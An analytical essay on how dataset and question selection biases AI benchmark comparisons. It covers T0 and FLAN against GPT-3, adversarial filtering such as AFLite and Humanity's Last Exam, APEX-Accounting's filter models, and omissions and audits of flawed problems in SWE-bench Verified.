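Anyone could have checked both reasons before running a model, since the difference in format is plain from the dataset and the overlap was already public. But the team also cited the unexplained gap in scores, so the exclusion was partly selection on the outcome. It's hard to know whether they would have looked as closely at LAMBADA if T0 had done well. They published every score, so readers can put the dataset back, which changes the count to 9 of 12.

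The omission matters less for the paper's main claim, that training on many prompted tasks helps a model with new ones. Including LAMBADA would have supported that claim, since T0's untuned starting model scored 10.7% on the version of LAMBADA where T0 scored 40.5%. T0 also beat its starting model on all 11 datasets in the main comparison.

### FLAN's 25 datasets and its opening figure

Wei and colleagues trained several versions of FLAN so that they didn't have to leave whole task types out of the evaluation. To test it on NLI, they trained a version on everything except NLI and the closely related paraphrase datasets. They did the same for each of the other types, so they could also test FLAN on question answering. This takes more computing than T0's design, and no single model has to handle all the held-out types.

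The FLAN paper's tables include 28 zero-shot scores for GPT-3, and the count of 20 wins in 25 matches them only if three are left out. GPT-3 is ahead on two of these, DROP and SQuADv2. The team had learned by email that GPT-3's "zero-shot" runs on these two used other questions about the same passage as examples, so the scores weren't comparable. That is a sound reason to exclude them, whichever model it favours. FLAN wins the third, SST-2, a sentiment test. Counting all three would make the result 21 of 28, or 75% instead of 80%.

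The count also depends slightly on the prompt. It is 20 with the wording that worked best for FLAN on a separate set of questions, but 19 with the average over all wordings, because Winogrande changes from a narrow win to a narrow loss. The Alignment Newsletter's summary of the paper's first version also gave 19 of 25, and did not discuss the choice of datasets.

Of the 25 datasets, FLAN tied with GPT-3 on COPA and lost on ReCoRD, Winograd, PIQA and HellaSwag. GPT-3's six highest scores in the tables are on these five datasets and StoryCloze. The FLAN evaluation did not exclude datasets because GPT-3 scored well on them. If a later team built a suite from the same 25 but dropped any on which GPT-3 scored above 75, to leave headroom, FLAN's record would go from 20 wins out of 25 to 19 out of 19. Excluding translation, which uses a different scale, FLAN's average lead would rise from 4.6 points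 to 10.2 (using its average over wordings).

This would mostly be an effect of which tasks are included, so running GPT-3 again would not remove it. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning does little for tasks that already consist of continuing a text, because the instructions are redundant. GPT-3 was trained to continue text, and many of these tasks are among its best. LAMBADA, perhaps the purest example, doesn't appear in FLAN's tables either.

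FLAN's opening figure does select on the outcome. It compares FLAN with GPT-3 on NLI, reading comprehension and closed-book question answering, where the model has to answer from memory. According to the caption, these are three of the ten task types the team evaluated, and instruction tuning substantially improved performance on them. FLAN beats GPT-3 on all 12 datasets behind the figure, by an average of 11.2 points, but trails it by an average of 6.7 points on the seven other language-understanding datasets in the comparison.

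A reader who saw only the figure would therefore think FLAN's lead is more than twice as large as it is over all 19. The rest of the paper corrects this. The abstract gives the full count, an appendix gives every score, and the main text reports that FLAN beat its own untuned version on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks.

### How far T0's count could move

FLAN's results also help estimate how T0 might have done on the datasets its developers left out, because the two models were built with a similar method and FLAN has scores on most of those datasets.

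| Datasets counted | T0 matches or beats GPT-3 on | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's 11 | 9 | 82% |
| Plus LAMBADA | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Plus Winograd, ReCoRD and PIQA, if T0 lost all three | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| Plus seven more question-answering datasets, if T0 won wherever FLAN did | 16 of 22 | 73% |

FLAN lost to GPT-3 on Winograd, ReCoRD and PIQA, although its average score on PIQA was only 0.1 points lower. It beat GPT-3 on all seven datasets added in the last row. T0 therefore probably missed some wins by leaving out question answering as a whole.

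FLAN is an imperfect stand-in for T0 because it has about 12 times as many parameters. Two of the seven added datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, test memorised facts, and larger models usually memorise more. If T0 lost both, its record would be 14 of 22, or 64%.

T0 is ahead on most datasets in every row. The choice of datasets may have raised its share of wins by a few to about 20 percentage points, but it does not account for T0's majority.

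A count of wins also leaves out the margins, which affect average performance. T0's largest win in the table of GPT-3 scores is 32 points on CB, which has only 56 validation questions, and its largest loss is the 45 points on HellaSwag.

### Prompts and BIG-bench

The comparison probably put T0 at a disadvantage in one respect. Sanh and colleagues wrote several prompts for each dataset and reported the median score. GPT-3's developers had reported results for only one prompt per dataset, and Sanh and colleagues believed it was the best prompt those developers had found by manual tuning.

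To check, they ran GPT-3 on the NLI dataset RTE with the same ten prompts they had used for T0. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the prompt that matched the one in its own paper, below the published 63.5%. Its median on the other nine was 53.0%, close to guessing. T0's median was 81.2%, about 18 points above GPT-3's published score and 28 above GPT-3's median on those nine prompts.

The larger figure may be too favourable to T0. The prompts came from the same group of contributors who had written T0's training prompts, so the style may have suited T0 better than GPT-3. The test also covered only one dataset, so it doesn't show how much GPT-3's other scores depended on a well-chosen prompt.

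The team also tested T0 on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection that many researchers had contributed to. They chose language tasks for which BIG-bench's maintainers had already prepared preliminary results and whose text contained only characters that T0 could read. These criteria had little to do with T0's strengths. The maintainers also supplied the prompts. On 13 of the 14 tasks, at least one of three versions of T0 beat all of the baselines, which were language models that Google had trained.

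This is good evidence that T0 generalises beyond the four held-out task types. It doesn't show how T0 compares with GPT-3, which was not among the baselines. Taking the best of three versions also gives T0 some advantage, though T0 alone beat its starting model on all 14 tasks, sometimes by only a point or two.

### Suites built from tasks that earlier models did badly on

The T0 and FLAN teams had a new model to test when they chose their datasets. Teams building "hard" suites usually choose tasks using older models' scores, before the models that will compete on them exist. The SuperGLUE team removed candidate tasks on which BERT scored too close to humans. BIG-Bench Hard, assembled by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues in 2022, consists of 23 BIG-bench tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater.

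Both rules bias comparisons with people against those earlier models. BIG-Bench Hard only included tasks on which human raters outscored the models, so the raters lead on all 23. That lead is real for those tasks, but it is not evidence that the same models trailed people across BIG-bench as a whole.

As the previous section explained, such rules also tend to favour a new model over the models whose scores were used to choose the tasks. In BIG-Bench Hard, this disadvantage is spread over several models, because a strong result from any one of them was enough to exclude a task.

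Task selection can also bias comparisons between two ways of prompting the same model. Suzgun and colleagues used BIG-Bench Hard to test chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The suite's tasks had been chosen using earlier results from prompts that asked for the answer directly, so it left out many of the tasks that direct answering, the baseline, handled best. A large gain on these 23 tasks is useful to know about, but the gain on an ordinary BIG-bench task could be much smaller.

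The suites give a fairer comparison between models that played no part in the selection. For example, if two teams tune the same base model on different sets of instructions, there is no obvious reason why a selection rule based on older models' scores would favour either. The comparison is less fair when one competitor resembles the reference model much more than the other does.

This also applies to T0 and GPT-3, because five of T0's 11 datasets come from SuperGLUE. BERT and T5, the model T0 was built from, learned by filling in hidden words, whereas GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word. If that makes BERT's strengths closer to T0's than to GPT-3's, SuperGLUE's rule would have worked slightly against T0, though this is a guess based on how the models learned, not a measured effect.

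As of 2026, the leading models score near the maximum on both SuperGLUE and BIG-Bench Hard, so neither suite is much help in telling them apart.

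## Filtering out the questions a reference model gets right

Benchmark designers can select individual questions as well as whole tasks. In adversarial filtering, they remove the questions that a chosen reference model answers correctly, so the remaining test is hard for that model by construction. The ARC Challenge set, an early example from 2018, contains only the school science questions that two simple programs both got wrong, one based on text search and the other on word co-occurrence.

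Three other datasets from the comparisons with GPT-3 have a similar history. Winogrande and HellaSwag were filtered with language models to remove easy material, and people wrote the questions in ANLI to make models fail.

### How AFLite works

AFLite is the filtering algorithm that Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced with Winogrande in 2020. It works in rounds:

1. Train the reference model briefly on a small part of the data. Then run every question through it and record the numbers it produces internally. These numbers are the model's representation of the question.
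2. Split the questions at random into two parts. Train a weak classifier, a very simple model that sees only the representations, to predict the answers in one part, and test it on the other part. Do this many times with different splits.
3. For each question, count how often the classifiers that had not trained on it predicted the right answer. If 45 out of 50 did, the question's predictability score is 0.9.
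4. Remove the most predictable questions, as long as their scores are above a set threshold.
5. Go back to step 2 with the questions that are left, and stop when a round removes very few or when the dataset reaches its target size.

BERT, the reference model, doesn't answer the questions directly. But if a very simple classifier can predict the right answer from BERT's representation of a question, BERT would probably get it right too.

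ANLI used human writers instead of a filter. A writer composes a question, sees at once whether the model answers it correctly, and has an incentive to keep trying until the model gets one wrong. Any bias this introduces is harder to measure than bias from filtering, because researchers can compare a filtered test with the set it was drawn from, while questions written against a model have no unfiltered original.

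### An experiment with 18 reference models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much the choice of reference model matters. They used 18 language models, including several sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and four datasets built without adversarial methods. MNLI and SNLI test natural language inference, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They filtered each test set with each model, then ran all 18 models on every filtered version.

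They adapted AFLite so that the weak classifiers learned only from training questions, and removed any test question whose answer those classifiers could predict. The models they evaluated were separate copies, trained on far more of the data than the copies used for filtering. If a model did badly on a test filtered with a copy of itself, the cause was therefore something the two copies shared, such as their original training.

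Filtering made the tests harder, and stronger reference models made them harder still. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. On the questions left after filtering with a large version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%. Guessing gets about 33%. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less, and most stayed far above chance.

Filtering also changed how the models ranked, and the ranking varied with the reference model, even when the team excluded each model's results on questions it had been used to filter. Filtering with strong reference models scrambled the order on MNLI and SNLI. On the other two datasets, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones, but the exact order varied.

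Models did especially badly on tests they had been used to filter. None rose in the ranking of 18 models, and nearly all fell several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at or near the bottom.

Phang and colleagues point out that some of the changes in ranking may be noise. A strong filter leaves mostly questions that no model can answer, so the models are close to guessing and their order becomes partly random. With the strongest filters on MNLI and SNLI, all 18 scores fell between about 35% and 45%, so neighbouring models were about 0.6 points apart on average. If a filtered test had 1,000 questions, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and many neighbours would swap places by chance.

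Noise is a poor explanation for why models fell in rank when tested on questions they had been used to filter, because noise should have moved some of the mid-table models up. But measuring the effect by rank can make it sound larger than it is. The top six models on the full MNLI test were within 1.2 points of each other, so a small disadvantage could move one of them down five places.

The filter also favoured questions that people disagree about. Five people had labelled each test question in MNLI and SNLI, and a question needed at least three matching labels to be accepted. The stronger the reference model, the lower the agreement on the questions that remained. Some of these questions may be truly difficult, while others may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

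Filtering out the questions a reference model gets right can raise the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer in the key, and that the model gets 90% of the other 970 right. Filtering leaves 97 of those 970. If the model gave the true answer to all 30 faulty questions, its answers are scored as wrong, so those questions stay too. Faulty questions then make up 24% of the test, up from 3%.

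Phang and colleagues think contested questions can still be useful if the scoring compares a model's answers with the whole spread of human answers. Ordinary accuracy counts only the majority label.

Their experiment is the best evidence that the choice of reference model matters, but it didn't include GPT-3 or T5, and its largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. The effect could be larger or smaller for today's models.

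### Questions written to defeat a model

Phang and colleagues also looked at two datasets that people had written to fool models. ANLI's writers targeted BERT-Large in the first of three rounds and RoBERTa-Large in the other two. The team trained its models on MNLI and SNLI and tested them on each round. About half the models scored at chance on the first round, and most did on the second and third, apart from the largest DeBERTa models.

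RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the two rounds written against it, probably because the writers had collected RoBERTa's particular mistakes and a separately trained copy made many of the same ones. Difficulty alone can't easily explain the score, because a model that found every question impossible should still get about a third right by guessing.

For AdversarialQA, a set of reading questions, people wrote separate questions to fool each of three models of increasing strength. Questions written against stronger models were harder for every model, and the targeted model's score seemed to drop slightly more than the others'. But only two of the 18 models tested, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, had been targets in either dataset, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about human-written questions.

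ANLI's writers were not trying to fool T0 or GPT-3, so there is no clear reason to think that the writing process favoured either model in the 2021 comparison.

### Filtering with frontier models in 2026

Benchmark designers still filter this way, now with the latest commercial models. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests models on bookkeeping tasks, such as reconciling accounts at month-end. Each task belongs to a "world", a simulated company with its own accounts and files. Experts wrote 599 candidate tasks, but leading models scored too high on them to leave much room for improvement.

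The team therefore ran Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the tasks. For each world with at least 16 tasks, they averaged the scores on the 16 hardest. They kept the ten worlds with the lowest averages, which gave a test of 160 tasks. The next-hardest world became a public practice set of ten tasks.

Benchek and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have lowered the scores of these three models and their relatives. They don't think it determined the ranking, because the filter models came from three different companies. They also note that successors of two of the filter models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked first and third out of nine.

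This is a fair point about rank, but a model can come first and still have lost much of its lead. The practice set gives some idea of whether that happened. The scores below are the percentage of marking criteria each model met.

| Model | Link to the filter | Main test | Practice set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Successor | 56.4 | 67.9 | +11.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | None | 52.6 | 52.4 | −0.2 |
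| GPT-5.6 Sol | Successor | 51.5 | 62.3 | +10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Filter model | 48.0 | 61.8 | +13.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | None | 42.7 | 44.1 | +1.4 |
| Grok 4.5 | None | 40.8 | 51.1 | +10.3 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | None | 37.0 | 38.0 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Filter model | 32.4 | 37.0 | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | None | 24.4 | 27.6 | +3.2 |

The filter models and their successors scored on average 10.2 points higher on the practice set than on the main test, while the other five models scored 3.1 points higher. Muse Spark is 4.6 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on the main test but 9.4 points behind it on the practice set. Benchek and colleagues had expected higher scores on the practice set because its world was the easiest of the 11. It was the easiest for the three filter models, but three of the five unrelated models scored barely higher or no higher on it.

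We would expect this pattern if the filter had lowered the scores of the models it used and their relatives. The evidence is weak, though, because the practice set has only ten tasks, all about one law firm. Judging by the margins of error on the main test, each practice score has a standard error of 7 or 8 points. Grok 4.5, which has no link to the filter, also gained 10.3 points.

The main test is therefore most reliable for comparing models unrelated to the filter, such as Muse Spark and GLM-5.2. It may understate Claude Fable 5's lead over Muse Spark and overstate Muse Spark's lead over Claude Opus 4.8. The top score of 56.4% is also a poor measure of how well models handle accounting in general, because the team chose the test for its difficulty.

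In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) filtered questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google team wrote new "seed" questions and gave each one four times to five models: two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. They kept a seed only if at least one model got it wrong at least once and reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd.

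*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one seed and three variations. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if they answered all its questions correctly on every try. Faisal names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, at 92.4%.

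The team discarded the easy questions that all five models got right on every try, so these figures probably overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general. The exam does show that leading models still make such mistakes, and that a high score on single tries can hide them.

A question's place in the exam also doesn't prove that any model finds it hard. Each seed had 20 chances to produce an error. If all five models answered every question correctly 98% of the time, about a third of the questions would still produce at least one error and pass the filter. This is the regression effect again, and it fades when models answer the questions a second time.

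### The argument over filtered tests

Sam Bowman, who worked on both SuperGLUE and the experiment with 18 reference models, now strongly criticises tests built entirely from one system's failures. In *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, he calls the method "unfixably broken" for benchmarking. He thinks a good test covers the language and skills that a task requires. When designers keep only the questions a model fails, the test's coverage depends on that model's weaknesses and can end up far from the original task. Low scores make the test look demanding, but it may measure the intended skill no better than it did before the filtering.

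Bowman also argues that such tests can't rank models fairly. The target model scores zero on the collected questions by design, and models similar to it score low. The ranking is therefore partly predictable without knowing how able the models are.

Bowman's objection to absolute scores goes further. Any system or person that ever makes a mistake, or a debatable judgement, would score zero on a test made only of those cases. Since even a competent person can score zero this way, a low score on such a test is not evidence of low ability. Bowman worries that people who cite these scores will underrate AI systems and prepare too late for their effects.

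Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, comes close to this extreme. It tested every question on leading models and removed any that at least one model answered correctly (Texas A&M, 2026). Those models' low scores were therefore partly a result of the filtering. DeepSeek-R1 came out after most of the screening, so its score wasn't lowered in the same way.

Bowman accepts adversarial methods for collecting training data, studying how models behave, and comparing the robustness of a known set of models. For benchmarks, he recommends deciding which skills and subjects matter, hiring careful workers to write a representative sample of questions, and checking the answers thoroughly. He thinks these tests can be small, since modern models no longer need a large training set for each one.

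The main argument for filtering is that writing new questions is slower and may still leave no headroom. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (Gupta, Ross and colleagues, 2024) points out that new datasets take a long time to write and check. Designers also can't be sure that hired writers aren't using AI. Even experts' questions may be too easy. Forty-two accounting experts helped create APEX-Accounting, and leading models still did well on the full pool.

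Models get high scores on a representative test of something they do well, and it takes many questions to separate high scores. Suppose that two models would score 95% and 96% on ordinary questions. If we treat their scores as independent, a test needs about 3,400 questions before that gap is twice its standard error. If we first remove four fifths of the questions, choosing only ones that both models get right, their scores fall to 75% and 80%, and about 560 of the remaining questions are enough.

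This kind of filtering saves a lot of computing time but less writing time, because someone still has to write about 2,800 questions to find those 560. Filtering also doesn't require building a test from a single model's failures, which is what Bowman mostly objects to.

### Using several filter models

Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of models as a compromise, but they did not test this. Whether such filtering helps depends on the rule for removing questions.

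Humanity's Last Exam removed a question if any of the models used for filtering got it right. Those models therefore all score near zero on the test, which makes it hard to compare them.

Gupta and colleagues did the reverse. In the first step of their SMART filtering method, they removed a question only if all seven filter models got it right with high confidence. They then put back a random tenth of those questions. Other steps removed near-duplicates and questions that all seven models could answer from the answer options alone.

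This shortened the science test ARC by 69% and MMLU by 43%. The best model's score on ARC fell from 93.9% to 83.0%, which nearly tripled the headroom. On ARC Challenge, 55.1% of questions were easy for all seven models, so questions that were hard for two simple programs in 2018 did not necessarily stay hard.

Filtering hardly changed the rankings. Gupta and colleagues compared the order of 29 models before and after, using a measure on which 1 means an identical order, and got at least 0.95 on each of three datasets. But many of the models' scores were already far apart, which makes the order easier to preserve. When the team repeated the filtering with four, five and six filter models, the share of questions removed stayed fairly stable, but that doesn't show whether a different group of filter models would change the ranking.

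Removing only questions that every filter model gets right does so little damage because each removal takes one correct answer from every filter model. The gap between any two of them, counted in questions, stays the same, so their order can't change, apart from chance variation in their answers.

A model that wasn't used for filtering may have got some of the removed questions wrong, and those errors no longer count against it. If a filter model gets 800 out of 1,000 questions right and an unused model gets 780, the filter model leads by two percentage points. The designers then remove 500 questions that all the filter models got right, of which the unused model got 480. Both models now have 300 correct answers out of 500, so they are tied.

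The outsider's advantage comes entirely from the errors it would have made on the removed questions, so the advantage is small for a very strong outsider and larger for a weaker one. Kelly and colleagues used essentially the same rule for their seeds, removing only those that all five models always got right. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, points out that no Google model came top of their exam. The filter used two of Google's models, but it probably gave GPT-6.2 Astra little help, because a model that strong would have got nearly all of the discarded questions right.

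The APEX-Accounting rule, which used the average score of three models, falls between these two. It spreads the disadvantage across three companies, but a world could still enter the test because one filter model did very badly on it.

### Leaving out the filter models, or plotting results by difficulty

Phang and colleagues advise against using the reference model's own score to show how hard a filtered test is. A stricter rule would leave filter models out of the ranking. This would remove the most affected scores, but related models would remain. On the APEX-Accounting practice set, the successors of two filter models gained 11.5 and 10.8 points, not much less than the 13.8 that Claude Opus 4.8 gained. In the experiment with 18 models, rankings also depended on the filter even among models that were not used for filtering.

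This rule also has a drawback, because designers usually filter with the strongest models available, which are the ones readers most want to see compared. The drawback matters less as newer models replace them.

A third option is to report results separately for each level of difficulty. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, start from the fact that an overall score is a weighted average:

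overall score = sum over difficulty levels of (share of questions at that level × score at that level)

If filtering changes only the shares of easy and hard questions, anyone who knows the original shares can use them to reweight the results and recover the original score. For example, a model that gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right will score 58% on a filtered test where one fifth of the questions are easy. If four fifths of the original questions were easy, it would have scored 82% on the original test.

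Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tried this on three sets of images. They measured each image's difficulty by the average error of many earlier models, then built harder versions of each set and trained networks on them. One network scored 69.1% on a harder version of the image test CIFAR10. From its results at each difficulty level, they estimated that it would score 76.4% on the original distribution, and it actually scored 76.7%.

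The method works only if the questions kept at each level are a fair sample of the original questions at that level. When the team also evened out the number of images in each category, one estimate was 78.8%, but the measured score was 75.0%.

Filtering on a single model's answers breaks the condition more severely. If the reference model gets 60 of 100 medium-difficulty questions right, filtering leaves only the 40 it got wrong, and it scores zero on those recorded answers. The same happens at every difficulty level, so no choice of weights can recover its original score. Plotting by difficulty corrects for a test that has become harder for every model, but not for one filtered on a particular model's answers.

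The random tenth that Gupta and colleagues put back can solve this problem, because it is a fair sample of what they removed. In the example with 1,000 questions, the designers would put back 50 of the 500 they discarded. The filter model would get all 50 right and the outsider about 48. Counting each of these questions ten times gives totals of 800 and about 780, which restores the original lead. The estimate is less precise than running all 1,000 questions, but it requires only 50 extra questions per model.

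## Removing broken or unusable tasks: the SWE-bench Verified example

Evaluators also remove questions for technical reasons, such as software that won't run or a wrong answer key. This can favour one model even though nobody picked the questions for their difficulty. Questions that fail to run may come mostly from one subject that a model is unusually good or bad at. People may also look for faults mainly among the questions a model got wrong.

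Both issues have affected SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software repairs. "Problem" is a clearer word for each repair than "task", which developers often use, because each repair earns a single pass or fail, as a question does.

### How developers chose the 500 problems

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Each problem starts from a bug report or request that the project's programmers have already dealt with. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The patch must pass all of the hidden tests, which check that it fixes the bug and doesn't break anything else.

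Many of the original problems were unfair because the description was vague or the tests rejected good solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the problems. Three developers read each problem, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it, which eliminated 68.3% of those reviewed. From the rest, the team kept as many of the problems with the longest repairs as possible and drew the others at random.

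The reviewers read every problem in the sample, whether or not a model had solved it, so they did not select problems by outcome. The review still had a large effect, raising GPT-4o's best score from 16% to 33.2%. To check whether the review had just removed hard problems, the team compared scores within bands of estimated repair time. Scores rose within the bands too, most clearly in the two easiest, as we would expect if the removed problems were unfair.

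The review was less thorough about tests that are too easy to pass. Reviewers rated every problem for vague descriptions and for tests that reject valid solutions, but they could report lenient tests only in an optional comment.

### Problems that would not run

Some of the 500 problems are hard to run. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, mentions on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that some tests need internet access and some old code clashes with the software packages it requires. Several evaluators have left such problems out.

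The share of problems omitted limits how much the omission can change a model's score. Suppose a model passes *k* of the *n* problems it attempted, and the evaluator omitted *m* others. Its score on the full set must lie between *k*/(*n* + *m*), if it would have failed every omitted problem, and (*k* + *m*)/(*n* + *m*), if it would have passed them all.

| Evaluation | Problems used | Omitted | Width of the possible range (points) |
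|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 477 | 23 | 4.6 |
| Epoch AI | 484 | 16 | 3.2 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 489 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic, later releases | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Epoch AI expects the real effect of its omissions to be far below 3.2 points. At least one earlier run by another evaluator had solved 11 of the 16 problems, so most of them are solvable. Leaving out all 16 would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

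Omitted problems are still not a random sample. OpenAI published its list of 23, and Willison gives the number of problems from each project, so we can compare the two:

| Project | Problems in the 500 | Omitted by OpenAI | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | 2 | 1% |
| SymPy | 75 | 0 | 0% |
| Sphinx | 44 | 4 | 9% |
| Matplotlib | 34 | 7 | 21% |
| Astropy | 22 | 3 | 14% |
| Pylint | 10 | 3 | 30% |
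| The other six | 84 | 4 | 5% |

If the 23 problems had been omitted at random, about 11 would have come from Django and one or two from Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. The actual omissions therefore help a model that is weak on Matplotlib. If it scored 40 points lower there than on everything else, the smaller share of Matplotlib problems would raise its overall score by nearly half a point. This is a small effect, but developers do advertise leads of that size.

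### GPT-5's 74.9%

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on 477 problems. Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) had announced 74.5% on all 500 and noted that OpenAI's scores used the smaller set. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reported that some observers asked whether OpenAI had dropped a few inconvenient problems to finish ahead.

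GPT-5's score means it solved about 357 of the 477 problems. (No whole number of solved problems rounds to 74.9%, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs.) On all 500, it would score between 71.4% and 76.0%, a range that includes Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5%. To stay ahead, GPT-5 would have needed to solve at least 16 of the missing 23, or 70%. It might well have done so, since it solved 75% of the others. Claude Opus 4.1 could have scored anywhere from 73.3% to 78.1% on OpenAI's 477. We can't tell from the published scores which model would lead on a shared set.

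Even on a shared set, a lead of 0.4 points would mean little, because each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points by the formula from Miller used earlier. The companies also used different scaffolds, the software that lets a model read and edit files. Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that a custom scaffold raised one Claude model's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.0% on all 500 problems with the minimal tools used for *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard run by the testing company Vals AI. That is below the 71.4% it would have scored by failing all 23 omitted problems, so the omissions can't explain the whole gap between this score and the reported one.

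There is good evidence that OpenAI did not choose the omissions to beat Anthropic. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* listed the same 23 problems in April 2025, almost four months before Claude Opus 4.1 came out. It also gave the lower bound for GPT-4.1's score, which would fall from 54.6% to 52.1% if the missing problems counted as failures. The GPT-5 announcement listed the problems again but left out the lower bound.

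OpenAI wrote in one note that it omitted the problems because they "could not run on our infrastructure", and in another that their solutions "did not reliably pass" there. If "solutions" means the original human-written ones, as seems likely, the rule for omitting problems doesn't depend on any model's score. Anthropic ran all 500 problems, so the obstacle was probably OpenAI's set-up and not a permanent fault in the problems.

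Including the 23 missing problems couldn't reverse GPT-5's lead over OpenAI's earlier model o3, which scored 69.1% on the same 477 problems. GPT-5 solved about 28 more than o3, so it would still be ahead if o3 had solved all 23 and GPT-5 none.

### OpenAI's audit of the failures

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI took the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked any flaws they reported.

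They found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a fix for three. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

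OpenAI's later post *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains why such faults are common. Programmers wrote the tests to check one specific change to their own project, often after a long discussion that the model doesn't see. They weren't trying to write a test that any correct solution would pass.

Brand and Denain had already estimated in June 2025 that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was faulty. They read 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five best systems had solved and judged 14 invalid, using a strict standard to get an upper estimate. The 82 problems that OpenAI judged faulty are 16.4% of the benchmark, even though its reviewers read little more than a quarter of the problems.

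### What deleting the flawed problems would do

Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 problems, for a score of 80%. If it failed all 82 flawed problems, deleting them would raise its score by almost 16 points, to 95.7% (400 out of 418), even though it had solved nothing new.

OpenAI did not rescore models this way. It stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same.

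Some increase would be fair, since a model shouldn't lose marks for a correct solution that a bad test rejects. But the size of the increase depends on how many of the flawed problems the model had passed, and models do pass some of them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. If a model with 400 passes had solved 31 of the 82, deleting all 82 would give it a different score:

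| Flawed problems passed | Score on all 500 | Score after deleting the 82 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 95.7% |
| 31 | 80.0% | 88.3% |
| 66 | 80.0% | 79.9% |

Two models that tie on the full benchmark could therefore score very differently after tasks are removed. The audit would probably favour o3 and similar models, because the reviewers looked only at problems that o3 had trouble with. Adversarial filtering, by contrast, puts its reference model at a disadvantage.

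A pass on a flawed problem can also suggest that the model may have already seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved one problem that required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced the parameter. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or details of certain problems from memory. If an evaluator deleted only the flawed problems that a model had failed, passes that came from leaked answers would still count towards the model's score.

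By September 2026, deleting the 82 problems would have changed the top scores very little. Vals AI reports 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 on all 500, which is 15 failures, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Deleting them would put its score between 96.4% and 100%. Memory of the published fixes probably explains some of those passes, though stronger models may also be better at guessing what a project's programmers would have written.

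### Auditing passes as well as failures

An audit of failures can find tests that are too strict but not tests that are too lenient, so correcting scores this way can only raise them. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark runs only the test files that the programmers changed as part of the original fix. A patch can break something those files don't cover and still pass.

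For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked project maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, to judge patches that had passed the benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. The patches came from AI agents released between mid-2024 and the second half of 2025. METR doesn't regard this result as a fixed limit on ability, because the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Maintainers can also reject working code for reasons such as style, so the share of passing patches that are wrong is probably lower than the share rejected.

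A fair audit takes random samples of both passes and failures, and the reviewers don't know which are which. The corrected score is then

(pass rate × share of passes upheld) + (failure rate × share of failures overturned)

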